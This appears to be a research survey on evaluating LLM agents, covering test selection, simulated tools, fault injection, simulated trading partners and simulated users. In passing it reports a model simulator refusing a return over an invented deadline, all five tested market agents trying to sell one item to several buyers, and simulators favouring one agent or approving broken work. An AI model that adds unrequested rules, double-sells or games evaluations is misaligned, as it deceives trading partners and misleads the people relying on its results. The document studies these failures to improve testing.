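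NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering all combinations of four to six conditions for very strong assurance. With four values per condition, this takes at least 256 tests for four conditions and 4,096 for six. At the median cost of $3.26 per task in Ndzomga's software-repair data, running each test once would cost about $800 for 256 tests and $13,000 for 4,096.

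The recorded failures may also be simpler than failures in general. The researchers excluded 233 of the 342 medical recalls for lack of detail, and a failure that depends on many conditions is probably harder to diagnose and describe. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also caution that the method may be less effective for software that depends on sequences of events. Agents depend on such sequences. For example, a payment that goes through just before the agent checks the ledger has a different effect from one that goes through just after. The 2010 guide describes a variant of the method that covers the possible orders of events.

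A covering array also leaves out any value that the tester didn't list. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 to a software failure triggered by a single condition, a horizontal velocity higher than Ariane 4's. Tests limited to Ariane 4's range of velocities could have covered every combination of six conditions without exposing the fault. Testers are likely to miss such values in an open environment.

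There is little evidence yet on how many conditions interact in the failures of language-model agents. *TestifAI* (2026), which concerns deep learning systems generally, states as an assumption of its method that most failures need only a few conditions. *AgentAssay* (2026) addresses agents but measures coverage separately along five dimensions, including tools and language models, so a test set could include every tool and every model without trying each tool with each model. It combines the five results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any dimension is zero. Model coverage also requires a list of the models that the agent should support, and nobody can write the corresponding list for the tools in an open environment.

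### Picking a subset of an existing benchmark

A developer with hundreds of test environments may want to run only some of them. Many methods choose the subset using the results of earlier agents. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a computer through its screen, looks for a small set of tasks on which those agents' scores have nearly the same distribution as on the full benchmark. To check the choice, the researchers leave out one agent, select tasks using the other agents' results, and test how well the subset predicts the missing agent's score. Otherwise, they could choose a subset that predicts scores well only for the agents used to select it. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) notes that researchers usually calibrate such methods on a collection of different models, whereas a firm may be testing successive versions of a single agent.

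Ndzomga wants to rank agents cheaply, so he keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. If a proportion *p* of agents pass a task, the information it gives about their relative ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. On seven benchmarks, this filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, and the rankings stayed close to those from the full benchmarks. Scores were harder to predict than the rankings. When Ndzomga applied the best selection method for each benchmark to agents built on unfamiliar scaffolds (the software around the language model), the subsets explained 65% of the variation in scores, down from 90%.

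Asgari and colleagues compared methods that use only the descriptions of the tasks. They used published results for 12 to 101 agents on each of ten benchmarks, so they could evaluate every method without rerunning any agents. One method, category partition, sorts tasks by features such as project, length and whether the text includes an error trace, then takes one task from each category in turn until the budget runs out. Another uses a separate language model to rate how hard each task looks on several factors, and selects those rated hardest. They also tried a version of Ndzomga's filter that starts with the tasks whose pass rates are closest to 50%.

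The table shows the median results for 13 agents when each method picked 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified:

| Method | Error in estimated success rate | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.3 points | 27.4 |
| Category partition | 1.8 points | 29.0 |
| Pass rate closest to 50% | 12.6 points | 39.8 |
| Hardest, as rated by a language model | 25.8 points | 53.0 |

Choosing the tasks rated hardest exposed almost twice as many failures as choosing at random, but gave by far the worst estimate of the success rate. Category partition gave the best estimate but found hardly more failures than choosing at random. Asgari and colleagues saw the same trade-off across the ten benchmarks.

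Category partition had the lowest error on five of the ten benchmarks, but on a set of programming-contest problems its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random choice, possibly because it overrepresents small categories. It divides SWE-bench Verified into 89 categories, 30 of which contain a single task. Those 30 tasks make up 6% of the benchmark but 30% of the chosen 100. The five largest categories hold 35.4% of the benchmark and supply at most ten of the chosen tasks. Asgari and colleagues use the unweighted success rate on the subset as their estimate. Weighting each category by its size, as in stratified sampling, would correct this imbalance, but not the one caused by taking the longest task in each category first.

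A perfect prediction of the full benchmark score can still be a poor prediction of performance in use. Ndzomga points out that benchmark tasks are usually the ones that were convenient to collect, not a random sample of the situations an agent will face. A firm can reduce this problem by weighting task classes according to the usage profile, but only for classes that the benchmark contains.

### Why a good average can lose a rare failure

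Suppose five of the firm's 1,000 test environments involve a lost payment reply. The agent fails those five and passes the other 995, so its score is 99.5%. A random subset of 100 environments has a 59% chance of containing none of the five. The agent would then score 100% on the subset, an error of only half a percentage point. By the usual standard this would be an excellent subset, although it omits the only evidence that the agent pays twice.

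Methods that select tasks for ranking agents can make this loss more likely. If 98% of earlier agents passed the tests in which a reply is lost, each of those tests would give less than a tenth as much information about ranking as a test with a 50% pass rate, and Ndzomga's filter would remove them. The removed tests may still be important if a new agent would fail them.

*How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) examines how to choose between two agents using a subset of tasks. It reports the estimated score and its margin of error separately from the groups of tasks the subset must include and the wrong decisions the evaluator can accept, because the score doesn't determine either of these. For the purchasing agent, the firm could require a minimum number of tests with lost replies in every subset, regardless of how much they contribute to the average. It would then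 choose the remaining tests to estimate the overall failure rate, and give the required ones only the weight that the usage profile assigns them.

### Partition testing against random testing

Software testers have long disagreed about whether it is worth dividing inputs into classes. Supporters of partition testing argue that random tests waste effort on near-duplicates and can miss whole classes. Supporters of random testing reply that it takes little work, gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, and doesn't depend on the tester's ideas about which situations are alike.

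Some arithmetic shows when each side is right. Suppose there are 100 equally likely situations and the agent always fails in four of them. Ten random draws, with repeats allowed, find at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 33.5%. Now let the tester split the situations into a class of 10 and a class of 90, and draw at random within each:

| Where the four failures are | Five tests in each class | One test in the small class, nine in the large | Ten random tests |
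|---|---|---|---|
| All in the small class | 92.2% | 40.0% | 33.5% |
| All in the large class | 20.3% | 33.6% | 33.5% |

Giving each class five tests is far better than random testing if the small class contains the failures, and clearly worse if it doesn't. Dividing the tests in proportion to class size is never worse than random testing. If class *i* has failure rate θᵢ and receives *n*ᵢ tests, the probability of missing every failure is the product of the terms (1 − θᵢ)^*n*ᵢ. Because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean, this product with proportional numbers of tests is at most (1 − θ)ⁿ, the probability that *n* random tests miss every failure when the overall failure rate is θ. But the improvement can be as small as the tenth of a percentage point in the table.

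Partition testing therefore finds many more faults only when the tester has some idea of where they are and puts extra tests there. Results for agents fit this pattern. When Asgari and colleagues ran a fifth of each benchmark, category partition found more failures than random choice on the programming-contest problems (46 against 37.2) but fewer on a 50-task software-repair set (5 against 7.2). Features such as project and length are apparently a poor guide to where agents fail. Choosing the tasks that a language model rated hardest on several factors found more failures than random choice on all ten benchmarks. Rating every task cost about $45, and the ratings can be reused for other agents.

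However, the ratings are based on the task's description, and Asgari and colleagues caution that they may not work when difficulty comes mainly from how tools behave or from conditions during the run. For example, an order for 400 boxes of gloves has the same description whether or not the payment service's reply will get lost.

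## How can an agent be tested on tools that are not known in advance?

To test how an agent handles a lost reply or an unfamiliar tool, testers need tools whose behaviour they can control. Live tools are poorly suited to this because many published servers don't respond, some soon change, and every test payment would move real money. Testers can instead use a simulator, a program or language model that imitates a tool, a partner or a whole environment.

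A tester can use a simulator to give an agent tools it has never seen and check whether the agent reads their descriptions, notices bad results and stops when it should. These tools stand in for ones that nobody has written yet, which a simulator cannot reproduce.

### Building a simulated tool

A simulated tool has five parts. In a stand-in for the purchasing agent's payment service, they could work like this:

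1. The interface description gives the agent the tool's name, purpose and inputs, such as an order number, a recipient and an amount.
2. The stored state is a ledger of all payments so far. The tool that pays and the tool that lists payments must share it, or their replies will conflict.
3. The response rule checks each call, updates the ledger and produces a reply. If the order number is unknown, for example, it returns an error and leaves the ledger alone.
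4. A fault layer sits between the agent and the response rule. It can delay, alter or drop anything that passes through.
5. The outcome check reads the ledger after the run and counts the payments for each order.

The tester has to decide whether the fault layer drops the agent's request or the service's reply, since the agent sees the same timeout either way. An agent that always retries would get full marks on a test set with only lost requests, so the set needs to include lost replies too.

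The outcome check should use the ledger rather than the agent's final message, so that an agent gets no credit for a payment it only claims to have made. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) records every call on the server for this reason.

### Program code or a language model?

In the simplest design, a programmer writes the response rule as code. ToolEmu (2023) replaced that code with a language model, which received a tool's description and the history of the run, and wrote what the tool would plausibly return. Testers could then look for dangerous behaviour without building the tools. Later systems gave the model more structure. In SynthTools (2025), the model first checks whether a call is valid and then writes a reply that fits the stored state of the task.

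The largest advantage of simulating tools with a language model instead of code is that the model can respond to any call to any tool that has a description, not only the calls a programmer foresaw. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), for example, generates tool outputs from the documentation of MCP servers.

Code simulates tools more consistently than a language model does. The same call in the same state gives the same reply, and a recorded payment stays in the ledger. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model that tracks the state by rereading the conversation, and shows how this can cause errors. In a hospital task, GPT-5.2 simulated the tools and added two empty rooms that were not in the specification. The agent put a patient in one of them and failed, because the task required a different room. In another task, GPT-5.2 left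 the only suitable specialist out of a staff list. In a third, it refused a product return because of a deadline that the task did not impose. The same agent passed all three tasks when Gemini 3 Flash simulated the tools.

A coded environment takes work to build but costs almost nothing to run, while a language-model simulator needs little preparation but a model call for every tool call. OccuBench has 382 tasks with an average of 16.2 tool calls each, so running one agent through all of them once takes about 6,200 simulator calls. A language model can also do most of the work of building a coded environment. ClawEnvKit generated 1,040 environments around coded mock services for about $80 in model fees.

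A third option is to replay recorded replies. The simulator in *Firefly* (2026) searches a store of real calls for one that matches the agent's. If it finds an equivalent call, it returns the real output unchanged. Such outputs made up 78.9% of the replies agents received. If only a minor detail differs, a language model adapts the recorded output. If nothing matches, the agent gets an error. The replies are therefore realistic, but an agent that takes a sensible route nobody recorded will get an error that the real tool would not have returned.

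For the purchasing agent, code is the better choice for payments and the ledger, because the firm needs an exact count. A language model could write the product descriptions and search results, where small inconsistencies matter less.

### Can anyone solve the generated tasks?

An automatically generated task may be impossible, and in the results an impossible task looks just like a hard one. Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin (2026), in *AutoGym*, deal with this by working out the solution before they build the environment. One of their examples is close to the purchasing agent's work. A manager suspects that metals suppliers in the Asia-Pacific region are delivering late, and asks whether they are "hitting the mark this quarter". AutoGym builds the task in this order:

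1. A language model writes a blueprint. It states which records the solution needs, how to calculate the answer and which distractions to add.
2. The system creates the data: a log of 800 deliveries and a table of 200 company policies.
3. It calculates the answer from the finished data, without relying on the figures in the blueprint. Of the 96 relevant deliveries, 78 were on time. That is 81.25%, below the required 90%.
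4. It derives the scoring rules from that answer, and repairs or discards the task if something doesn't fit.

One distraction is a second policy with a threshold of 85%, which applies to a different measure. An agent that used that threshold would still correctly conclude that the suppliers are falling short, so the scoring rules also check which threshold the agent used. Another is that the log returns only 50 rows at a time, so an agent that stops after the first page misses nearly half of the deliveries.

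Noronha and colleagues generated two sets of 350 office tasks and kept 297 and 280 of them. People checked that every kept task had a reachable answer and correct scoring. A task counted as hard for Claude Opus 4.6 if the model's average score over eight runs was below 0.30. In the more difficult set, the share of hard tasks fell from 57% (about 200 tasks) before the repairs to 39% (about 109) afterwards. The researchers attribute the fall to defects in the environments, answers and scoring, which a tester who skipped the repairs would have mistaken for failures by the agent.

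AutoGym can also adjust how hard its tasks are. Hard tasks made up 10% of the final set with mild settings and 39% with demanding ones, compared with 21.5% of a set written by human experts. But when a language model rated the demanding set on seven qualities, it gave its lowest score, 78 out of 100, to the realism of the tool interfaces.

OccuBench has 382 tasks covering 100 kinds of professional work, such as customs processing and train dispatch. To select them, it runs each candidate task several times, with and without a reference plan, and discards those that agents always or never complete. The remaining tasks are solvable with the simulator used in those runs, but they may not be solvable with another simulator or with real tools.

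OccuBench's main result for unfamiliar tools comes from its fault tests. Hu and colleagues compared nine agents under four conditions:

| Faults | Average completion rate |
|---|---|
| None | 67.5% |
| Visible errors, such as timeouts | 62.6% |
| Silent faults, such as missing fields or outdated values | 53.4% |
| About half of each | 54.4% |

Silent faults did more damage because the agent had no sign that a result was wrong. However, in OccuBench every fault disappears after a few calls, and the correct response to a visible error is to retry. When a payment may already have gone through, retrying is the mistake the firm most wants to detect.

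The other three systems have weaker checks or have used less of what they generated:

| System | Scale | Check that tasks are solvable | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-World | 50 tasks drawing on 5,571 live tools | Tests each tool, and checks that a task gives a reason to use the chosen ones | Agents planned well but often failed to meet the task's constraints |
| ProEvolve | 200 versions of one online shop, with 3,000 tasks | A reference agent works through each task, and unit tests check the code | GPT-5's success rate varied between 45% and 77% over four versions |
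| ClawEnvKit | 1,040 environments using 15 services | A single language-model call looks for impossible tasks | One model scored between 53% and 69%, depending on the software around it |

ProEvolve, the system from *The World Won't Stay Still*, represents the shop as a graph in which tools connect pieces of data. It changes the graph by adding a feature such as a wish list, merging a chain of calls into one new tool, or withdrawing a tool. Li and colleagues tested five agents on only one of the 50 sequences of versions. Without memory of earlier tasks, all five did worse after the withdrawals than just before them. But each version had its own tasks, so those in the last version may have been harder. Giving agents a record of their five most recent conversations did not reliably help.

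ClawEnvKit shows that a fault test can be too easy. Its mock services return random errors on 25% of calls, yet every agent received a perfect score for recovery, so this part of the test couldn't distinguish between them. ClawEnvKit also recommends a smaller set of 104 environments as a cheap substitute for the full set, stating that scores on the two differ by less than 2%, but its own results show larger gaps. MiniMax M2.5 scored 43.6% on the full set, behind MiniMax M2.7, and 51.4% on the small one, ahead of MiniMax M2.7.

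### A test for unfamiliar tools

Developers can combine these methods to test the purchasing agent on unfamiliar tools. They first hold out whole families of tools. If they work with three parcel trackers and hold out only a fourth, it probably also takes a tracking number and returns a status, so the agent can succeed by copying what worked before. If they hold out every tool that deals with customs duties, the agent has to learn from the descriptions what such a tool is for. A large tool library can supply the families. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 50,011 tool interfaces into 52 categories, although tools in different categories may still share conventions.

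Orders that involve customs may also be harder than others, whether or not the tools are new. The tester can separate this difficulty from the effect of unfamiliarity by rotating which family of tools is left out of development. One version of the agent is developed without customs tools and another without parcel trackers, and both take the same tests. The difference between their scores on customs orders estimates the effect of unfamiliarity. Developing two versions is practical if it means writing instructions and examples, but takes far more resources if it means training a model.

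The remaining changes can be made to tools the agent already knows:

| Change | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| New names and order of inputs | "amount" becomes "sum_due" and moves to the end | Make exactly the same payment |
| New convention | The description says that amounts are in cents | Send 400,000 to pay 4,000 euros |
| New interface during the task | After the agent accepts an offer, the payment service requires a reservation and then a confirmation | Read the new description and complete both steps |
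| Timeout | The reply to a payment goes missing, in some runs before the money moves and in others afterwards | Check the ledger before trying again |
| Stale data | The ledger leaves out payments from the last three minutes | Wait and check again, or ask a person |

The tester needs to pair each changed run with an unchanged one that has the same order and sellers. Renaming an input should not change the ledger, so a program can compare the two outcomes directly. The tester has to repeat both runs and compare how often each fails.

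Changing a tool in the middle of a task takes more work because few systems do it. ToolQA-D, an earlier benchmark that Li and colleagues describe, changes the names, inputs and response formats of tools. In ProEvolve, agents finish all their tasks in one version of the shop before they see the next. C-World's software layer for moving deadlines can also end a login session during a task. A tester could use a similar layer to replace the payment service while an order is still open.

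A test should inject faults into chosen calls rather than random ones. If a quarter of calls fail at random, three quarters of payment attempts go through normally, and most faults affect harmless searches. C-World's fault layer can intercept a particular call and repeat the same fault in every run, so every agent encounters it at the same point.

A tool held back from development may still be familiar to the agent, because the underlying language model's training data may include the tool's public documentation. Giving the tool invented names and conventions makes that training less likely to help. For example, if a tool takes amounts in cents, an agent that assumes euros out of habit will enter 4000 to pay 4,000 euros and send only 40, even if its model was trained on the documentation of many other payment services.

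### How closely do simulated tools match real ones?

The most direct evidence comes from *MCP-Persona*, in which Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) simulated tools that normally require a personal account. They set up test accounts on the real services, wrote valid calls by hand, and had a language model turn these into faulty ones, for example by leaving out a required field or exceeding a limit. They recorded how the real tools responded, then had a language model write code that reproduced the behaviour. For comparison, they built simulators from the documentation alone.

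They then took 50 real calls to the office application Lark, half successful and half failed, and checked whether each simulator gave the same result:

| Simulator built from | Successful calls that also succeeded | Failed calls that also failed | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded calls | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 94% |
| Documentation only | 12 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 58% |

Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so the documentation did little to help predict whether a call would succeed. The simulators built from the documentation rejected more than half of the valid calls and returned generic error messages instead of the service's own codes.

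The 94% figure applies to one application. It doesn't measure how far a simulator drifts over a long run, because Wang and colleagues restored the correct stored state before every comparison. A reply also contains more than success or failure. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) scores simulated replies on their format, facts, completeness, consistency with earlier steps and handling of cases such as empty results.

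A simulator can also be evaluated by how it affects the final verdict on the agent. In *Gecko* (2026), a language model read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had succeeded. It recognised 96.7% of successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones, and 87.5% of failures with either. On this benchmark, simulating the tools made the judge miss more successes but not more failures.

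Xi and colleagues ran nine agents on C-World's 50 tasks, first with live tools and then with a language model writing the tools' replies. They conclude that simulation can reliably replace live tools, based on a rank correlation of 0.883 between the agents' simulated results and their live results after the first turn. A correlation of 1 means an identical order, and 0 means no relationship. With the overall scores from the full live runs, the same formula gives only 0.60. GPT-5.2, for example, came third with simulated tools and seventh in the full live runs. The simulator may be less accurate over long runs, but the live and simulated scores also combine different measures, and nine agents are too few for a precise estimate.

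Hu and colleagues tested what happens when the simulator itself changes. They ran eight agents on OccuBench with three different language models playing the tools:

| Simulator | Average completion rate | Pairs of agents in the same order as with Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.9% | All 28 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 63.4% | 24 of 28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.3% | 21 of 28, with one tie |

They conclude that a capable simulator gives reliable rankings, and say that the four pairs Qwen reversed had small gaps. But the gap was not small for Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.7, where Kimi led by 10.2 points with Gemini and trailed by 2.3 with Qwen.

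The GPT-5.2 row shows why relying on rankings is risky. With this simulator, the average score fell by more than half, yet three quarters of the pairs of agents stayed in order, by a count from the published scores. A firm choosing between two agents might not notice the problem, but the scores would be useless to a firm that needs to know whether its agent fails 2% or 40% of orders. Part of the drop may also come from the choice of tasks, since OccuBench kept only those that agents had solved with Gemini as the simulator. Hu and colleagues therefore advise checking again that tasks are solvable after any change of simulator. Even perfect agreement between two language models would not show that either behaves like a real hospital or customs office.

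### Do generated tools only resemble familiar ones?

A language model that simulates a tool draws on the software and documentation in its training data. The agent's own model has probably learned from much of the same material, so the simulated tool is likely to behave as the agent expects. The tools that cause trouble in real use may be the ones that behave differently. Hu and colleagues argue that language models make good simulators because they have seen so much documentation and respond gracefully to unexpected inputs. Both traits are drawbacks when testing an agent on unfamiliar tools. Real tools can respond badly to unexpected inputs, and in Wang and colleagues' comparison, a simulator returned generic errors instead of reproducing the particular behaviour of a real service.

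One reply is to base simulators on recordings of real tools, as Wang and colleagues and *Firefly* do. Yue and colleagues train a language model on real requests and responses so that it can also answer calls that were not recorded. Recordings contain oddities that a generator would not have produced. But testers can record only existing tools that they have access to, and future tools may have different oddities.

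Another approach is to let a program choose the changes. ProEvolve finds some of its new tools by taking random walks through the graph of the shop, which can produce combinations that nobody would have suggested. AutoGym picks the structure of a task and its distractions separately from the subject matter. Both systems produce new arrangements of familiar parts, however, and a language model still does much of the remaining work. ProEvolve uses one to select the most useful shortcuts and the most realistic withdrawals, which probably removes the strangest candidates.

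A tester can also use different models for the agent and the simulator. OccuBench found no clear sign that agents do better when the simulator runs on the same model. Qwen 3.5 Plus ranked fourth as an agent when Gemini simulated the tools and sixth when it simulated them itself. This result is reassuring about favouritism between particular models, but it doesn't address the effects of training material that most language models share.

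The most modest answer is that a test does not need to include future tools, only to show whether the agent relies on tool descriptions and results or on habit. A payment tool that counts in cents can show this even if no real service uses one. But this assumes that an agent that copes with invented surprises will also cope with real ones, and none of these studies checked that with tools that appeared afterwards.

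A firm could test an agent on each newly published tool, using a test account, before letting the agent use that tool in its work. The firm would then compare the results with the agent's score on held-out families of simulated tools. If the agent completed 80% of tasks with the simulated tools but only 55% with the next 40 real ones, the simulated tools were too easy, and the firm could use recordings of the failures to build harder ones.

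## How can unknown interaction partners be represented?

An unfamiliar tool usually comes with a description of its inputs and purpose. An unfamiliar seller's agent may publish a card that lists its abilities, but the card won't show the agent's lowest price, how it bargains or whether it keeps its promises. The tester has to choose or build a few partners to represent all the others.

### Working with strangers

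Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, described a cooperative version of this problem. They challenged researchers to build an agent that can work with teammates it has never met, without agreeing on anything in advance, as a footballer does in a pick-up game abroad. They proposed comparing two such agents like this:

1. Draw a task at random.
2. Draw a team from a pool of possible teammates. The team must be able to reach a minimum expected score.
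3. Remove one member at random.
4. Put one of the two agents in the empty place and record the team's score. Then do the same with the other agent.
5. Repeat, and add up the scores. The agent with the higher total is the better teammate for that pool.

A different pool could reverse the result. The procedure also assumes that all team members want the same thing, but a seller gains from a higher price. The minimum score excludes hopeless teams, but the firm needs to know what its agent does with a hopeless seller.

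An agent tested only with copies of itself can do well in development and badly with unfamiliar partners, because the copies share its habits. Suppose the purchasing agent's language model also plays the sellers, and both sides treat the first price within budget as final. They close every deal quickly. But if another company's seller opened high, expecting a counter-offer, the purchasing agent would accept that price whenever it was within budget.

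### Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) tests how well agents handle unfamiliar players. The agents are programs that learn simple video games by trial and error. Each test scenario combines a "substrate", the game world and its rules, with a "background population" of other players. The agents under test, called the focal population, can practise in the substrate without limit but never meet the background population before the test. A low score therefore suggests trouble with unfamiliar players rather than with an unfamiliar game.

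If *m* of the players are focal, the score is their average expected reward:

(1/*m*) × Σ E[*R*ᵢ], summed over the focal players *i*.

The expectation covers random draws from both populations. Scenarios vary the mix in three ways:

| Mode | Players | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | Mostly focal agents, with a few strangers | Whether the group's cooperation survives a minority of outsiders |
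| Visitor | Mostly strangers, with a few focal agents | Whether an agent can fit in with other players' customs |
| Universalization | Copies of a single focal agent | What happens if everyone behaves like this agent |

A designer creates a background player by choosing a behaviour and rewarding a learning program for producing it. Simple code can then combine several learned behaviours. In a game where players must clean a river for berries to grow, one background player cleans only if others do. Researchers then watch each candidate for 10 to 30 rounds and reject any that doesn't behave as intended. Leibo and colleagues built about 85 scenarios in 21 substrates this way.

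They tested three learning algorithms, each also in a "prosocial" version whose players shared their rewards. In two coordination games, the prosocial versions of two algorithms scored about as well as the ordinary versions when they played among themselves. In the test scenarios they scored closer to random play, because they had learned only to cooperate and selfish players took advantage of them. But in the river game, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random. The universalization tests showed that some agents in one game had specialised in a single role, and copies of the same specialist did badly together.

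*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) kept this protocol. Neither version tests language, but *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division between tested agents and background agents in a market of language-model agents. In this market, 100 agents running on the same base model trade second-hand goods for 30 simulated days. The researchers then copy the market, switch 20 of the agents to the model they want to test, and continue for seven days. The 20 agents keep their goods, trading histories and unfinished deals.

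It is harder to guarantee that language models are unfamiliar with each other. The three base models in BazaarBench are also among the five tested models, so in 9 of the 45 test runs the tested agents traded with 80 agents running on the same model as themselves. Even different models may have learned from much of the same text.

### Choosing a few sellers

A tester can choose partners that differ in behavior, such as their opening prices, concessions and reply times. But some differences don't matter. For example, a chatty seller and a terse one provide nearly the same test if both refuse to bargain.

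Different instructions also do not always produce different partners. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees in four parallel markets, and people really exchanged the goods from one of them. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its chance of selling an item, or on the price once the analysis allowed for the owner's higher asking price. Changing the language model did affect the price. The same item sold for $2.68 more on average when the seller ran on Claude Opus 4.5 instead of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, in a market where the median price was $12. A test environment that gives one model ten seller personalities may therefore contain fewer than ten distinct kinds of seller.

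It is often better to choose partners that call for different responses. Stone and colleagues compare a good team player to a toolbox, with one tool for each class of teammate and a way to recognise which class it has met. A test set needs at least one partner for each tool. Suppose two sellers send the same opening message, offering gloves at 10 euros a box. If one would accept 8 euros and the other would not lower its price, the agent should bargain with the first and either accept or decline the second's offer. The tester needs both sellers, even though their opening messages are identical.

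Testers can also find partner types by combining possible goals with levels of competence. A seller may want repeat business, a quick profit, or payment for goods it doesn't have, and may pursue any of these well or badly. These combinations suggest sellers that a tester might overlook, such as an honest one that reads 400 boxes as 40. Another is a seller that promises the same item to several buyers, which all five models tested in BazaarBench tried to do under ordinary instructions that didn't encourage cheating.

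Conversely, a skilled seller may reveal a buyer's weakness. In Project Deal, the average price was $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus and $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku. Participants rated the deals equally fair whichever model had represented them, so user complaints might not have revealed the difference.

For the purchasing agent, a tester might choose four types of seller that need different responses and run 50 orders with each. These results are invented:

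| Seller type | Share of real orders | Best response | Orders handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its price | 45% | Accept or go elsewhere | 49 of 50 |
| Opens high, then gives way | 35% | Make a counter-offer | 48 of 50 |
| Replies late with a better price | 15% | Wait, if the deadline allows | 46 of 50 |
| Adds a fee to the invoice after the deal | 5% | Compare the invoice with the accepted offer before paying | 5 of 50 |

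When results are weighted by each seller type's share, the agent handles 92% of orders correctly, but it fails nine times out of ten with sellers that add a fee. Another agent that handled 45 of 50 orders correctly with every seller type would look worse, with an average of 90%.

The better choice of agent could change quickly. Dishonest sellers might seek out the first agent if they learned that it pays their fees. If their share rose to 30% and the other types shrank in proportion, the first agent's average would fall to 70% while the second's stayed at 90%. The firm should therefore look at the lowest result for any type as well as the average. It should also keep at least one type out of development, or its developers may only teach the agent how to handle the four types.

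### Simulated users

The purchasing agent also deals with people, such as the colleague who needs the gloves. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark of customer-service agents, a language model plays the customer. It receives a private description of what the customer wants and writes to the agent one message at a time. The agent has tools, a database and a set of company policies. After the conversation, a program checks whether the database matches the expected result. The benchmark has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In a later version, *τ²-Bench* (2025), the simulated customer has tools too, so the agent may have to guide the customer through an action that the agent cannot take itself.

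In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared these simulated users with people. With GPT-4o as the agent throughout, the success rate across all 115 shop tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, depending on which of four models played the user. They then gave 18 tasks to participants in four countries, choosing three tasks for each possible number of agent successes, from zero to five, in five simulated runs.

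The simulated average for the 18 tasks was thus 50% by design. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. That looks close, but errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On tasks with no simulated successes, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of people. On those with 60% simulated success, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Seshadri and colleagues measure such errors with

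Σ *w*ᵢ × |*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|,

where *h*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ are the success rates with human and simulated users at difficulty level *i*, and *w*ᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. The result was 15.1 percentage points. Some of this is probably chance, since an agent that really succeeds 20% of the time will fail all five runs in a third of cases.

The average also hid differences between groups. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of US participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. The simulated results were less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an error of 20.3 points compared with 11.7. Testing an agent in a firm whose simulated colleagues all write in one style would not reveal such a gap.

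In a larger comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer on all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, mostly using GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulated users tended to give all their details at once and stay polite when things went wrong. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's.

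The researchers combined behaviour, task results and ratings of the agent into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users. Telling a simulator about the known differences between simulated and human users did not help either. In a trial on 50 tasks, a prompt describing these differences lowered GPT-5-mini's score from 70.9 to 64.6.

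People's judgments of success also differed from the automatic check's results. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Neither measure is enough alone, because a customer may be delighted with a refund that company policy forbids, and the database may be correct even after an exhausting conversation.

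Some results are more encouraging. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), reviewers judged only 4 of 312 simulated replies to be wrong, and the agent's scores changed little when another model played the user. Simulated users can still be unrealistic as a group when each reply is plausible, for example if a hundred replies in a row are all polite and complete. *τ²-Bench* found fewer simulator errors in a telecoms setting that tightly restricted what the user could do. A manager who can only approve or reject an order is much easier to imitate than a colleague who explains in free text what gloves the laboratory needs.

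Another option is to train a simulator on real conversations. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that general assistants playing the user mentioned most of what the user needed but sounded unnatural, while most trained simulators sounded natural but left more out. Real conversations still beat the best simulator by 28.2% on naturalness and 8.0% on coverage of the task. But training a simulator can be worthwhile. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compared an assistant trained with a role-playing language model to one trained with a simulator that had learned from human messages. People preferred the first to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, about chance, although its scores with its training partner had risen. Like Melting Pot's agents, it had adapted to its partner without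 getting better with others. People preferred the second to the untrained assistant 58.1% of the time.

### Can a tester tell a bad simulator from a good one?

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users to test whether existing quality measures could detect them. The faults included pursuing the wrong goal, dropping a requirement, stopping early, approving broken work and favouring one agent. Three sets of measures from earlier studies detected six, five and six of the ten. None detected the favouritism, although it changed the ranking of the agents. Simulators that approved broken work also received higher combined scores than normal ones.

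The likely reason is that a simulated user can write like a person without making the decisions a person would make. For example, a simulated manager might match real managers in tone and message length but approve every order, so the purchasing agent would never have to handle a rejection. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) therefore compares real and simulated users on both success rates and the kinds of failure that occur.

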